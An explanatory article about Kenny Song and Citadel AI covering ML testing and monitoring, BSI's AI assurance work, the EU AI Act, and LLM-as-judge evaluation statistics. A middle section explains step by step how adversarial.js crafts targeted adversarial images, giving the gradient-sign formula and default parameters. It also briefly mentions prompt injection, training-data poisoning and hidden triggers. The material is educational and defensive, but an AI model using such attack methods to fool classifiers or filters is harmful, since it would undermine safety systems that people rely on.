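# Kenny Song and Citadel AI on testing and assuring AI systems

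## From Google's machine learning systems to a testing company, 2017–2020

Kenny Song is an American AI specialist and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Citadel AI, a Tokyo company whose software helps other organisations test, monitor and govern their AI systems. Testing and monitoring matter because a wrong answer from an AI model usually looks like a right one, and most organisations that buy or build a model have no easy way to tell how often it errs in use. In its slides for a Japanese symposium, *AIセーフティ強化に関する研究開発プロジェクト速報* (2025), the company reports that its users include the British Standards Institution, which certifies products against technical standards, and the AI evaluation department of an American hospital. It also reports a research contract from NEDO, a Japanese state agency that funds technology.

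This kind of work is called AI assurance. It involves measuring and checking an AI system, and communicating the results, so that others have grounds to trust it. Song's example, in NYU Shanghai's *Alumni Voices*, is a medical company with a model that makes predictions from X-ray scans. Suppose the company trained the model at one hospital, and a second hospital with different scanners wants to use it. Testing covers the checks people make before the second hospital starts using the model, such as running it on scans of varying quality and counting errors separately by sex or age group. Monitoring covers the checks on live inputs and outputs after that, partly to detect data drift, which is a change over time in the data a system receives compared with the data its makers trained or tested it on. The new scanners may produce darker images; two years later the hospital may replace them, or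 start to see older patients. The model would keep returning predictions without crashing, but more of them may be wrong.

Song studied mathematics and computer science at NYU Shanghai and graduated with its first class in 2017, having already interned at Google. A conference biography, O'Reilly's *Kenny Song* (2018), lists him as product manager for a system called TensorFlow Extended (TFX) at Google Brain, then Google's deep learning research group. It also lists earlier engineering and product roles at Google Shopping, at Jigsaw (a sister company of Google) and at Project Loon, which tried to deliver internet access from balloons. In 2025, Song told the podcast Practical AI that he worked at Google Brain from 2017 to 2020.

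Song was a product manager whose team's responsibilities included TensorFlow and TFX, according to the 2018 biography and his own account. The venture investor UTokyo IPC describes a larger role on its Japanese portfolio page, *株式会社Citadel AI*, presenting him as an engineer who led the TensorFlow development team.

### What TFX does

Google released TensorFlow, its free toolkit for building and training machine learning models, in 2015. It spread quickly but lacked a complete system for running models in a product, as the Google engineer Konstantinos Katsiapis explained in *Towards ML Engineering* (2020). Google's older system of that kind, Sibyl, handled only a limited range of models. In 2017 the company launched TFX internally to supply the missing parts.

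The first components of a TFX pipeline gather the training examples, compute summary statistics and create a schema, a written description of what the data should look like. Another component checks each new batch against the schema. In the X-ray case, a schema might specify the image size and the usual range of brightness, so a batch from a wrongly configured scanner would fail the check before it reached the model. Katsiapis likens this to a unit test, a small automatic check that programmers write for a piece of code.

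Next, the pipeline converts the raw data into a form the model can use, trains the model and tunes its settings. One component then measures the model's accuracy on labelled data, including chosen subsets of it, and another checks that the model will run on the machines meant to serve it. A model that passes goes into service, on anything from a data centre to a phone. Engineers can then compare incoming data with the training data, and a gap between the two is a warning. Google's internal version can also retrain the model automatically when new data arrives. Throughout, TFX records which data and code went into each model, so engineers can trace a fault back through them.

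Katsiapis acknowledges a limit to these methods. A test of ordinary code can show exactly what the code does in a given case, but a test of a model yields only a statistical summary, such as the percentage of correct answers on one set of examples. Realistic examples unlike the training data are also hard to produce. Even a careful team will therefore deploy models without having tested them under every condition they will meet, which is the main reason to monitor models as well as test them.

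In October 2018, Song and a Google engineer, de Laroussilhe, presented TFX to outside developers in London in a talk titled *Machine learning in production with TensorFlow Extended (TFX)*. By 2020, thousands of people inside Google's parent company were using the system, and it produced tens of thousands of models a day. Katsiapis names Song among more than a hundred collaborators who were not on the team at the time, but does not specify what each contributed.

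This experience gave Song the idea for a company. He told Practical AI that Google could afford "hundreds of platform engineers" to build such infrastructure for internal use, but most other organisations could not. He saw an opportunity to sell them the model monitoring and data validation parts.

Song's argument was about staff more than software, so it holds up reasonably well even though Google released a free public version of TFX in early 2019. Any company could then have had much of the same code, but it would still have needed people to install and run it, and Katsiapis concedes that the system's flexibility left users with more complexity to manage. The public version also could not yet retrain models continuously. It was still unclear whether companies would pay.

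### Adversarial examples in a web browser

After Google, Song first took up a different problem, the security of machine learning. He moved to Tokyo in March 2020 on a scholarship from Japan's education ministry and researched the subject at the University of Tokyo. In November he released adversarial.js, a free library with a demonstration that runs entirely in a web browser. It generates adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose, often in ways people cannot see, so that a model gives a wrong answer.

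Song announced it in *Breaking Your Neural Network with Adversarial Examples* (2020), an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian non-profit. In the article's central example, a neural network classified a slightly altered picture of a stop sign as a 120 km/h speed limit sign with 99.9% confidence.

The library contains several attacks, and the one that repeats many small steps is a good one to follow through. To a computer, the stop sign is a long list of brightness values, here between 0 and 1. The attacker picks the desired wrong label, "120 km/h", runs the picture through the network and computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gives that label a low probability. The attacker then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For every brightness value, this shows whether a slight increase would push the loss up or down, and how steeply.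 Engineers use the same calculation to train networks, except that in training they adjust the network and leave the picture alone. The attacker ignores the steepness, keeps only the sign, and moves each value one small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Since the altered picture has a new gradient, the attacker computes it afresh and steps again. In symbols, each round replaces the picture x with

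clip( x − α · sign( ∇ₓ ℓ( f(x), t ) ) )

where f is the network, t the target label, ℓ the loss, ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the picture and α the size of the step. "Clip" means that any value more than a distance ε from its original goes back to that limit.

By default, adversarial.js sets the limit ε at 0.1, the step α at 0.01 and the number of rounds at ten. A brightness value that starts at 0.50 and moves down every round therefore finishes at 0.40, exactly on the limit. One that moves down seven times and up three finishes at 0.46. Ten steps of 0.01 cannot exceed 0.1, so clipping to the limit would have no effect before an eleventh round.

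One explanation for why such small changes matter, which Song repeats in adversarial.js' *Non-Technical FAQ*, is that an image has so many values that tiny changes add up. For example, a toy model might multiply each of 10,000 brightness values by a weight and sum the results. If the weights average 0.01 in size, shifting every value by 0.1 in the harmful direction moves the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 10.

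Song adds that he is not sure what the accepted answer is, but he offers a second explanation. Standard model training assumes that future data will come from the same source as the training data, and an attacker deliberately picks data that does not. Data drift breaks the same assumption by accident, so this project was more closely related to Song's work at Google than it appears.

Song lists risks beyond road signs. Attackers could impersonate other people to a facial recognition system, slip posts past a content filter, or add bytes to malicious software so that an antivirus program lets it through. He told the technology site TechTalks that adversarial examples were "just one problem" (*Create adversarial examples with this interactive JavaScript tool*, 2020); attackers can also corrupt a model's training data, plant a hidden trigger in the model, or copy the model by querying it. Song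 compared machine learning in 2020 to the early internet, when people built applications assuming everyone else meant well.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacked images and train the model to classify them correctly. Another is admission control, which screens inputs before the model processes them. Song wrote that no method worked everywhere and many had proved ineffective, so system owners should consult an expert. The warning was fair, but Song had an interest in giving it as co-founder of Citadel AI, which is how he signed the article.

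Song's stop-sign demonstration is limited evidence that such attacks would work on a real car, because it involved only a small network running in a browser. The network has just two convolutional layers (the layers that scan an image for local patterns), and the attacks in the library need full access to the model's internals, though Song notes in the adversarial.js FAQ that other attacks don't need it and that one altered image can fool several models. The attacks are also unreliable, even on these small networks. TechTalks reported that in many cases they did not work consistently, and that in some the altered picture only lowered the network's confidence in the correct label, without producing the label the user had chosen. Results depend on the method. By Song's account, a single large step is weak, repeated small steps succeed most of the time, and the strongest attack in the library,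 which searches for the smallest change that works, always succeeds.

Six years later the problem remains open. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 attack-resistant image classifiers, reports that the highest accuracy under attack is 75.28% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and 62.12% on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. Those tests allow much smaller changes than Song's default, about 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.016 for ImageNet on the same scale. Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The most robust ImageNet model classifies 78.8% of them correctly, about 12 points below the best ordinary model. The newest model in the survey dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is now possible.

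A model that resists small changes to an image doesn't necessarily classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images built to make a given classifier disagree with another, its choices matched people's about half the time, no better than chance, while the majority view of other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. Because the images were designed to produce disagreement, the result for the classifiers overstates the gap on everyday images. But 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images agreed with people only 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar showed in *It Takes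 Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) that newer models that describe pictures in words are vulnerable too.

### Founding Citadel AI

Song had gone to graduate school partly to find a co-founder. He found one online, Hironori "Rick" Kobayashi. Kobayashi had graduated in engineering from the University of Tokyo, spent his career at the trading house Mitsubishi Corporation, and was then running Indiana Packers, an American meat-processing company. Both wanted to start an AI company in Japan, according to the University of Tokyo's *Building a citadel of reliable AI for the real world* (2022). Kobayashi returned to Japan in June 2020. In October the pair joined FoundX, a university programme that gave them a free room and had its start-ups report their progress to one another twice a week.

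They founded the company on 10 December 2020, with Kobayashi as chief executive and Song as chief technology officer. JETRO, the government trade agency, gives the same date in *Citadel AI Inc*. Song attributes the founding to the gap between Google's resources and everyone else's. This fits the dates better than UTokyo IPC's account, which links the founding to Western worries about AI reliability and cites the European Union's draft AI law. The EU published that draft in April 2021, four months after the company began.

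Citadel AI first planned to protect companies against adversarial attacks, a fashionable research topic at the time, but the plan lasted only a few months. Song recalled on Practical AI that companies were not interested, and described the subject as "a very interesting research problem, but less interesting commercially". The firm turned to testing and monitoring predictive models, which output a label, a number or a probability.

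This is one founder's recollection, nearly five years later. In 2022, Song told the University of Tokyo that research into the "security risks — reliability risks" of AI had led him to the market for testing and monitoring, and he mentioned no false start. The two versions are compatible, and the later one is more convincing because it includes a mistake. The customers' reaction is understandable, since an adversarial attack requires an attacker with a motive and some knowledge of the model, while data drift can affect any company whose customers or equipment change. The lack of buyers showed what companies feared in 2021, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the attacks might become.

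The company must have changed direction quickly. By May 2021 it had a trial version of a monitoring product, Citadel Radar, and more than ten companies were soon trying it, according to The Bridge's *Japan's Citadel AI secures seed round to automatically detect errors in predictions*. Kobayashi said the product was needed because a model receives only clean data during development, but once in use it receives whatever people type in, including ordinary mistakes.

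## Testing predictive models and working with the British Standards Institution, 2021–2023

By September 2022 Citadel AI was selling a second product, Citadel Lens, alongside Radar. Lens tests models before customers put them into use. The University of Tokyo likened Lens to a health check-up and Radar to a bodyguard. Song told the university that open-source software had made it relatively easy to build a model, but evaluating and monitoring one was still difficult. He and three other engineers did all the technical work.

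### What Citadel Lens tests

Lens tests a model by sending it inputs and examining the outputs, so it does not need access to the model's internal workings. In a case study on the UK government's website, *Citadel and BSI partner to provide comprehensive AI assurance techniques*, Citadel AI says this lets the same software test many kinds of model from different organisations, even after their developers change the design. An auditor can also use it to test another company's model without seeing the code.

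Citadel AI's *第7回 AI原則の実践の在り方に関する検討会【公表資料】* (2023), a set of slides for a Japanese government hearing, lists the main tests: resistance to noise, areas the training data covered poorly, suspected label errors, fairness and explanations. The slides don't describe the company's algorithms, but the usual methods for these tests are well known.

The simplest test, and arguably the most useful, is to count errors separately for each group of cases. Suppose a hospital tries an X-ray model on 1,000 scans, 900 from its old scanner and 100 from a new one. The model reads 97% of the old scanner's images correctly and 77% of the new one's, so it gets 873 + 77 = 950 right, or 95% overall. A buyer who saw only the overall figure would not know that the model misreads almost one in four scans from the new machine, or that those 100 scans produce 23 of its 50 errors. Citadel AI (2024) gives a starker example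 in its slides of a model that is 93.7% accurate overall but only 42% and 50% accurate in its worst regions.

Lens can also count errors for combinations of groups, such as gender and race together, which can reveal problems that separate breakdowns hide. For example, a model might be tested on equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and be right for every white man and Black woman but only 80% of Black men and white women. Its accuracy would then be 90% for men, women, white patients and Black patients alike, so checking gender and race separately would show no disparity.

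Splitting the data more finely, however, leaves fewer cases in each group. An accuracy of 77% measured on 100 cases has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. On ten cases, the margin is about 26 points. An evaluator who compares 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about two false alarms, even if the model performs equally well for every group. Software makes these comparisons easy to run, but a person still has to decide which gaps are real.

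In a noise test, the software alters copies of the test cases, for example by blurring or darkening them, and checks how often the model's answers change. These alterations are much milder than the attacks in Song's adversarial.js. In the toy model with 10,000 brightness values, coordinated shifts of 0.1 moved the total by 10. If the shifts go up or down at random, they mostly cancel out and the total typically moves by only about 0.1. A model can therefore pass a noise test and still fail under attack, though blur is probably a more pressing worry than attacks for most hospitals.

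Software can find suspected label errors by looking for cases where the model gives a high probability to an answer other than the recorded one. If a model gives a 99% probability of a fracture and the record shows none, a radiologist should look at the scan again. Either the record or the model could be wrong, especially if the case is unusual. Wrong labels also distort the model's score. If 2% of the recorded answers in a yes-or-no test are wrong, a perfect model scores 98%.

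Lens can explain a single prediction, a model's predictions for a subgroup, or the model as a whole. When a model locates several objects in one picture, Lens can explain each detection separately. A common way to explain a prediction without access to the model's internals is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the output changes. If covering a printed marker in the corner of an X-ray changes the diagnosis, and covering the lung does not, the model has probably learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. These explanations are good at exposing such mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that a model is sound, because it may rely on something else in the next image.

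In the 2023 slides, Citadel AI claimed that Lens cuts verification time by 95%, which would turn 20 hours of work into one. It gave no baseline or method and does not appear to have published either since, so this remains a vendor's claim. Ready-made tests surely save time over writing each one by hand, but someone still has to collect labelled scans from the new machine and decide what error rate a hospital should accept, which may take longer than running the tests.

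### Monitoring before the answers arrive

Counting a model's errors requires knowing the correct answers, which often arrive late once the model is in use. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. UTokyo IPC, an investor in Citadel AI, argues that by the time people have labelled enough cases to detect a problem, it may already have caused harm. Radar checks the data for warning signs instead of waiting for the correct answers.

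Some signs of trouble can be detected from a single input. A patient's age of 430 is invalid because it breaks a rule about possible values. An X-ray of a dog might satisfy every such rule but still be an outlier, because it is unlike anything in the training data. Radar can block suspect inputs as well as report them. Blocking protects the model, but a patient with unusual anatomy may also look like an outlier, so someone needs to examine the blocked inputs.

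Drift appears only across many inputs. Citadel AI doesn't specify how Radar measures it, but one common measure is the population stability index. An engineer divides a value such as brightness into bands and compares the share of cases in each band during training (e) with the share now (a):

Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Suppose 20% of the training scans were dark, 60% medium and 20% bright, and this week's shares are 50%, 40% and 10%. The index's three terms are 0.275, 0.081 and 0.069, which add up to 0.425. Banks, which have long used the index for credit models, often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift.

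Such an alarm does not prove that accuracy has fallen. If the model is as accurate on dark scans as on bright ones, overall accuracy stays the same. If it is less accurate on the new scans, as in the two-scanner example, a rise in their share from 10% to 50% would lower overall accuracy from 95% to 87%. The index could be identical in both cases. Accuracy can also fall without any drift in the inputs. For example, a recession can cause defaults among borrowers who look just like those who repaid before. It makes sense to have people label a sample of recent cases after an alarm, and to label some even when there is no alarm.

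### First customers and investors

The drinks group Suntory was an early user of Citadel AI's monitoring service. Suntory says its IT subsidiary tried the service in 2021 on AI systems already in operation. The group bought a stake in Citadel AI in March 2022, and by that autumn it was using the company's products on several systems, including one that predicts the return of shipping pallets. Suntory's endorsement is therefore partly an investor's, though it tested the product before investing. The IT company NTT Data tried Radar on public financial data. Citadel AI reports that the trial confirmed Radar could detect problems, but gives no detection rates. Citadel AI raised 100 million yen in seed funding in 2021 and 520 million yen in a larger round in June 2023.

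### The British Standards Institution chooses a partner

The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the UK's national standards body and also a certifier. It already assessed medical devices under EU law and wanted to assess AI under the EU's planned AI Act, so it needed a way to test datasets and models.

In May 2022, BSI began a programme to find a start-up that could help, with the innovation consultancy L Marks running the search. BSI's *Collaborating to solve the AI challenges of tomorrow* reports that the programme engaged 54 start-ups, shortlisted nine, selected four to participate and chose one, Citadel AI, as BSI's partner. The other three participants were Neuro, Fairly AI and KOSA AI. When BSI announced the partnership in April 2023, it did not explain why it had preferred Citadel AI. Being chosen from 54 start-ups is still better evidence than a customer's logo on a slide, because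 BSI had something to lose from a bad choice.

The partners planned to begin with health care, then move on to cars and biometric identification. BSI would use Citadel AI's tools to check fairness, bias and robustness, and to generate reports to support its assessments. Song said the company was honoured to work with an organisation that had "the same mission of making the world's AI systems more reliable".

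Song did not take a position on the AI Act in that statement, and he appears to have said little in public about regulation. Citadel AI discussed it more in its 2023 slides, where it described the EU's draft law and a New York City rule requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. It argued that businesses did not know how much to verify or how to keep doing it, and offered its two products as the answer. This is a fair description of the problem, though the company stood to gain customers from both laws.

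The UK case study, which Citadel AI wrote itself, links the tests to two documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias in AI systems, corresponds to Lens's error rates by gender, race, age and their combinations. ISO/IEC TR 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, corresponds to the tests with altered inputs. The company also says that, as of May 2023, its tools did not support large language models or other generative AI.

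The "TR" in these documents' names stands for technical report, which ISO uses to give information and not to set requirements. The two reports can help an evaluator choose suitable measurements, but they don't specify how large a gap between men and women is too large, or how much blur a model must withstand. A model therefore can't pass or fail them, though Citadel AI's statement that Lens can assess a system "against" them may suggest otherwise.

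### From a test result to a legal finding

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements of a law or standard. Sometimes the manufacturer may do this itself. In other cases it needs a notified body, which is an organisation that a national authority has examined and designated for the purpose. *Notification*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that these bodies are called "notified" because the authority then informs the European Commission and the other member states.

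A report from Lens can inform such an assessment but cannot replace it. Suppose the report shows that a model misses 9% of tumours in women over 70 and 5% in everyone else. A notified body still has to ask what the manufacturer intends the model for, whether a doctor checks every scan, and whether the test data resemble the patients who will be scanned. It also has to examine things that testing a model cannot reveal, such as the manufacturer's procedures for handling complaints and updates. Citadel AI writes in its 2025 profile for the Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, that it does not certify regulatory approval and that its results depend on the quality of the customer's data.

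AI Magazine (2024) reported that BSI had partnered with Citadel AI to offer this kind of testing as a service. In *AI Algorithmic Auditing and Dataset Testing (AA&DT) for the Medical Imaging Industry* (2025), BSI's Sam Roberts explained that clients upload a dataset and a model to a secure server, along with the performance figures they have calculated, and BSI checks them. One of his examples is a start-up in Asia that is raising money to bring a system for diagnosing eye disease to the EU and needs to show that the system works equally well on Asian and European patients.

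Clients can also withhold the model and send only its predictions. BSI can then count errors by subgroup, but it can't run its own noise tests, because those require new predictions on altered inputs.

BSI says a successful client receives a letter "affirming your claimed performance metrics". The letter is useful to an investor who suspects that a start-up has inflated its numbers. Confirming those metrics is much narrower than finding the product safe, since BSI could in principle confirm an accuracy of 77% as readily as 97%. BSI presents the service as voluntary preparation for the AI Act.

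Roberts overstated how many companies will need a third-party assessment when he said that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system would have to undergo one. Under the amended law, a manufacturer does not need one merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the existing rules for that product let the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, it may still do so, provided it also applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications to all the AI requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that give a legal presumption of conformity once the Commission has cited them in the EU's Official Journal.

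Few companies can use that route yet. In July 2026, BSI published EN 18286, a standard for quality management under the AI Act. BSI promoted it in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) as providing this presumption. But according to the Japanese consultant Ryuta Hamamoto, in *EU AI Act General Application Date August 2, 2026* (2026), the Commission had not cited EN 18286 or any other AI Act standard by 3 October.

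### BSI and the AI Act in 2026

When BSI chose Citadel AI, it expected to be assessing high-risk systems under the EU's new AI Act within a few years. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, postponed the main requirements for these systems. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the act's own list, such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delays as 16 and 12 months, respectively. The EU's stated reasons include late standards and the slow creation of national systems for assessing conformity.

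BSI has meanwhile moved closer to its goal of becoming a notified body for AI. In *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), it told customers that it was not yet operating as one. In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced that the Dutch accreditation council had given it temporary accreditation to assess biometric systems that identify people remotely, recognise emotions or sort people into categories. Accreditation recognises that an organisation is competent to do the work, but designation as a notified body is a separate step, which BSI did not announce.

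The amended AI Act allows notified bodies for medical devices, such as BSI, to assess medical AI against the act's requirements too, if the authorities have already checked their independence and their staff's competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the act itself by 28 January 2028.

The Commission had proposed an amendment removing the rules on testing datasets from assessments of medical devices and similar products, which could have made a tool like Lens much less useful to BSI. BSI (2026) objected in a position paper, warning that bias and gaps in the data might go undetected. It also quoted a provision under which a notified body that is not satisfied with the manufacturer's own tests "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". In the final text, the European Union kept the rules that the Commission had proposed removing. BSI sells such tests,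 so it had a commercial interest in the outcome, but its argument was sound because an assessor who cannot run tests has to trust the manufacturer's figures.

It is less clear whether BSI still uses Lens to run them. Citadel AI stated in July 2024 that BSI had formally adopted the tool worldwide, and in October 2025 it again listed BSI as a user. The evidence from BSI is older. Its UK case study, *EU AI Act Readiness Assessment and Algorithmic Auditing*, describes using Citadel AI's tools but was written before the AI Act became law, and the AI Magazine article dates from May 2024. Neither Roberts' 2025 presentation nor BSI's *About AI Performance*, which describes the current version of the service, names the company. The tests are of the same kind and draw on the same two technical reports, but BSI could be running them with either Lens or a replacement. Certifiers have little reason to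 advertise their suppliers, so the omissions aren't strong evidence against Citadel AI's account.

### Who judges and who supplies the instrument

In July 2025, BSI warned that "hundreds" of unchecked groups were selling AI audits. It told the Financial Times that many of them also developed AI, "raising concerns about independence and rigour". The insurer Armilla AI republished the article as *UK AI audit standard aims to crack down on 'wild west' operators* (2025). BSI was about to publish ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, which are a company's policies and procedures for handling AI. BSI sells such certification itself, so it had an interest in a standard that would make business harder for less careful competitors. Its concern is still reasonable, because a firm that both audits and sells AI may be lenient about methods it uses in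 its own products.

ISO/IEC 42006 covers audits of management systems, not tests of individual models, so it cannot be used to judge whether Lens is a good instrument. But BSI's concern about independence applies to both audits and tests. The arrangement with Citadel AI looks fairly sound in this respect, because Citadel AI supplies the software and BSI makes the judgement. Citadel AI also states in its Coalition for Health AI profile that it neither develops nor sells clinical AI models and holds no ownership stakes in its customers' AI products.

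Citadel AI sells Lens to developers as well as auditors, so a developer could adjust a model until it does well on the tests BSI is likely to run. Fresh data would be the best protection, since a model tuned to one set of scans will often do worse on another. In the service Roberts described, however, the client supplies the dataset. BSI can check that dataset for gaps and errors, but it can't easily tell whether the client chose the scans because the model does well on them.

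BSI also depends on the software being right. If Lens calculated a subgroup's error rate incorrectly, the mistake could pass into BSI's letter. Roberts described the service's methods as "extensively validated", without giving results. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the product in its catalogue of AI tools, but the entry, *Citadel Lens*, carries a disclaimer that the OECD has not vetted the catalogue's entries. A public comparison of Lens with other tools on models with known faults would be more informative than Roberts's statement or the OECD listing, and neither BSI nor Citadel AI appears to have published one.

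## LangCheck and the evaluation of language-model applications, from 2023

Around 2023, Citadel AI's customers began asking how to test applications built on large language models (LLMs), such as customer-service chatbots. Song told Practical AI in August 2025 that most came with a prototype. They worried that it would produce fabricated or offensive text, or be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a user types instructions designed to override the developer's. Kobayashi said banks and insurers were among the largest customers in Japan. They wanted chatbots in their call centres but worried that the chatbots could damage their reputations and their standing with financial regulators.

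Song thought language-model applications needed the same overall process as predictive models, with testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Their output is much harder to score. An X-ray either shows a fracture or doesn't, so an evaluator can calculate a model's accuracy, or its recall (the share of real fractures it finds). A chatbot can answer a question about refunds correctly in hundreds of ways, and its reply can also be accurate but rude, or polite but irrelevant. Evaluators therefore have no answer key from which to calculate accuracy or recall.

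### Turning text into scores

Citadel AI's first public response was LangCheck, a free Python library. Its code repository dates from 10 October 2023 (Ecosyste.ms, 2024). The library scores text that a programmer gives it, and the programmer sets a threshold that turns each score into a pass or a fail. In LangCheck's examples, a test fails if any reply scores 0.1 or more for toxicity, while a search of live logs picks out replies above 0.75. A threshold can also serve as a guardrail, an automatic filter on the running system. In the simplest example, the program checks each reply for banned words before the user sees it, and requests another reply from the model if it finds any.

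LangCheck's *Metrics* groups the metrics by what the evaluator has to supply besides the reply:

- Reference-free metrics need nothing else. Toxicity, scored from 0 to 1, is one example.
- Reference-based metrics need a model answer, usually one that a person wrote. Semantic similarity compares the meaning of the two texts on a scale from −1 to 1.
- Source-based metrics need a document. Factual consistency, from 0 to 1, should be low if a chatbot promises refunds for 60 days and the company's policy says 30.
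- Query-based metrics need the user's question, for example to score whether the reply is relevant to it.
- Text structure metrics check the format, such as whether the output is a number in a given range, and return only 0 or 1.
- Pairwise metrics need a question and two replies. They return 0 if the first reply is better, 1 if the second is, and 0.5 for a tie.

None of these fully replaces an answer key. For instance, semantic similarity can be high for "you can get a refund" and "you cannot get a refund", because the sentences differ by one word.

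Song told Practical AI that there were few standard metrics for generated text in 2023, especially outside English, and many of Citadel AI's customers worked in Japanese, Chinese or German. English metrics do not always work in other languages. For example, a common way to compare two texts is to count the word pairs they share, but Japanese is written without spaces between words, so the software must first split the text into words. The LangCheck documentation initially covered only English and Japanese metrics, and the company added German and Chinese later. The relevance and pairwise metrics still support only English and Japanese.

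The project has slowed down. Snyk's *langcheck* (2024) listed 20 versions and 20 contributors by December 2024, when Citadel AI released version 0.9.0. That was still the latest stable release in 2026, according to pepy.tech's *langcheck*, and the newest development version dated from 5 November 2025. The library had about 205,000 downloads in total and 4,700 in the latest month. These figures are a poor measure of the number of users because they include automated downloads, and one team's test system can download the library every day. Song described LangCheck as a good starting point for programmers who need one or two metrics, and the company's paid product as the option for larger projects.

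### Using one model to judge another

A toxicity score of 0.1 means little until someone compares it with what people find offensive. Company-specific criteria are even harder to evaluate, since no ready-made metric can be used to check whether a reply follows a particular retailer's refund policy. Song said most of the industry had settled on judge models, which are language models prompted to score an AI system's output. LangCheck has let users write their own judge prompts since version 0.8.0.

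In slides from November 2024, Citadel AI gives a full example of evaluating a chatbot that answers questions about NISA, Japan's tax-free investment accounts. The prompt for the judge model contains the user's question, the chatbot's reply and the rules that took effect in 2024. The judge model must give its reasoning first, then a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. Under the prompt's criteria, the chatbot must not hint at ways around the rules, even in fiction. In the example, a user asks for help with a comic about someone who cheats the investment limit, the chatbot suggests opening accounts at several banks, and the judge model gives the reply a 0.

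Daniel Whitenack, one of the podcast's hosts, objected to Song that using a model to evaluate a model seems circular, and that someone then has to evaluate the evaluator. Song replied that human judgement is the standard, and that the judge model is only a cheaper way to approximate it. In his procedure, a team first chooses criteria and has people label about 50 to 100 outputs. The team then writes a judge prompt, measures how often the judge's scores match the human labels, and revises the prompt, usually a few times. Once the match is close enough, the team can use the same metric in testing, monitoring and guardrails.

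Citadel AI sells software for this procedure as Lens for LLMs. *自動指標に基づく LLM アプリケーションの安全性評価*, by the company's 劉 (2025), describes how users can write a metric, try it on real outputs, label those outputs by hand, see a table of where the human and automatic scores differ, and open those cases. The product also logs and monitors live use. Kobayashi told Practical AI that the company was merging Radar's monitoring functions into Lens. He advised customers to begin with testing, because a metric that doesn't match their own judgement in tests won't match it in monitoring either.

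劉 illustrates the need for automation with a company whose 10,000 employees each use a chatbot five times a day, which comes to about a million exchanges over 20 working days. Citadel AI reports in its 2024 slides that it interviewed almost ten developers and found that they had independently arrived at methods similar to its own.

### What 100 labels can show

Song's reply deals with the circularity if the human labels are good enough to reveal the judge model's mistakes. Suppose people label 50 of a refund chatbot's replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and the judge model agrees on 45. Agreement is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 79% to 96%. With 90 matches out of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 83% to 94%.

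A bigger problem is that most replies are probably fine. If 5% are bad, 100 labels contain only about five failures, and a judge model that approved everything would agree with people 95% of the time. A better judge might catch four of the five failures but also reject nine of the 95 good replies, matching the human labels 90% of the time. Used as a guardrail, it would block nine good replies for every four bad ones. Its catch rate of 80% is also very uncertain, with an interval from about 38% to 96%.

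Cohen's kappa, written κ, is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. It is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, people approve 95% of the replies and the judge model approves 87%, so they would agree 83.3% of the time by chance. They actually agree 90% of the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.833) / (1 − 0.833), or 0.40, which is much less impressive than the raw agreement rate.

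The judge model also understates the chatbot's quality, since it approves 87% of replies and people approve 95%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

corrected rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the judge model's approval rate (0.87), q₀ is the share of bad replies it rejects (0.80) and q₁ is the share of good replies it approves (86/95, or 0.905). The result is 0.67 / 0.705, or 95%, as it should be. But q₀ and q₁ come from only 100 labels, so Lee and colleagues' method gives an interval of about 86% to 100%, even if the judge model scores a million more replies. The 100 human labels alone give a narrower interval of about 89% to 98%.

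This judge model is therefore misleading as a way to estimate how often the chatbot fails, because it rejects 13 of every 100 replies when only five are bad. It is quite good at finding failures, though, since someone who reads only the 13 rejected replies will see four of the five bad ones.

More labels would help, especially more examples of failures. Lee and colleagues' correction still works if the evaluator deliberately collects extra bad replies, as long as they are typical of the bad replies in real use. In one of their examples, which uses a weaker judge model, getting an interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 labels. Song's 50 to 100 labels are enough to start designing a metric but too few to show that it catches rare failures. In its 2024 slides, Citadel AI aims for about 100 cases for each use of a chatbot, such as summarising or translating, which is better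 than 100 overall.

A team that keeps revising a judge prompt until it matches 100 labels will partly be fitting it to those 100 cases. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) advises tuning the prompt on one set of labels and checking it on a separate random set, with at least 30 human labels for each system under comparison. Song's description of the procedure doesn't include this split, though it would be easy to add.

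### How well judge models agree with people

Judge models can agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other when the criteria are clear. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, six people each decided whether 30 replies broke a specific rule. The judge model agreed with them 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76).

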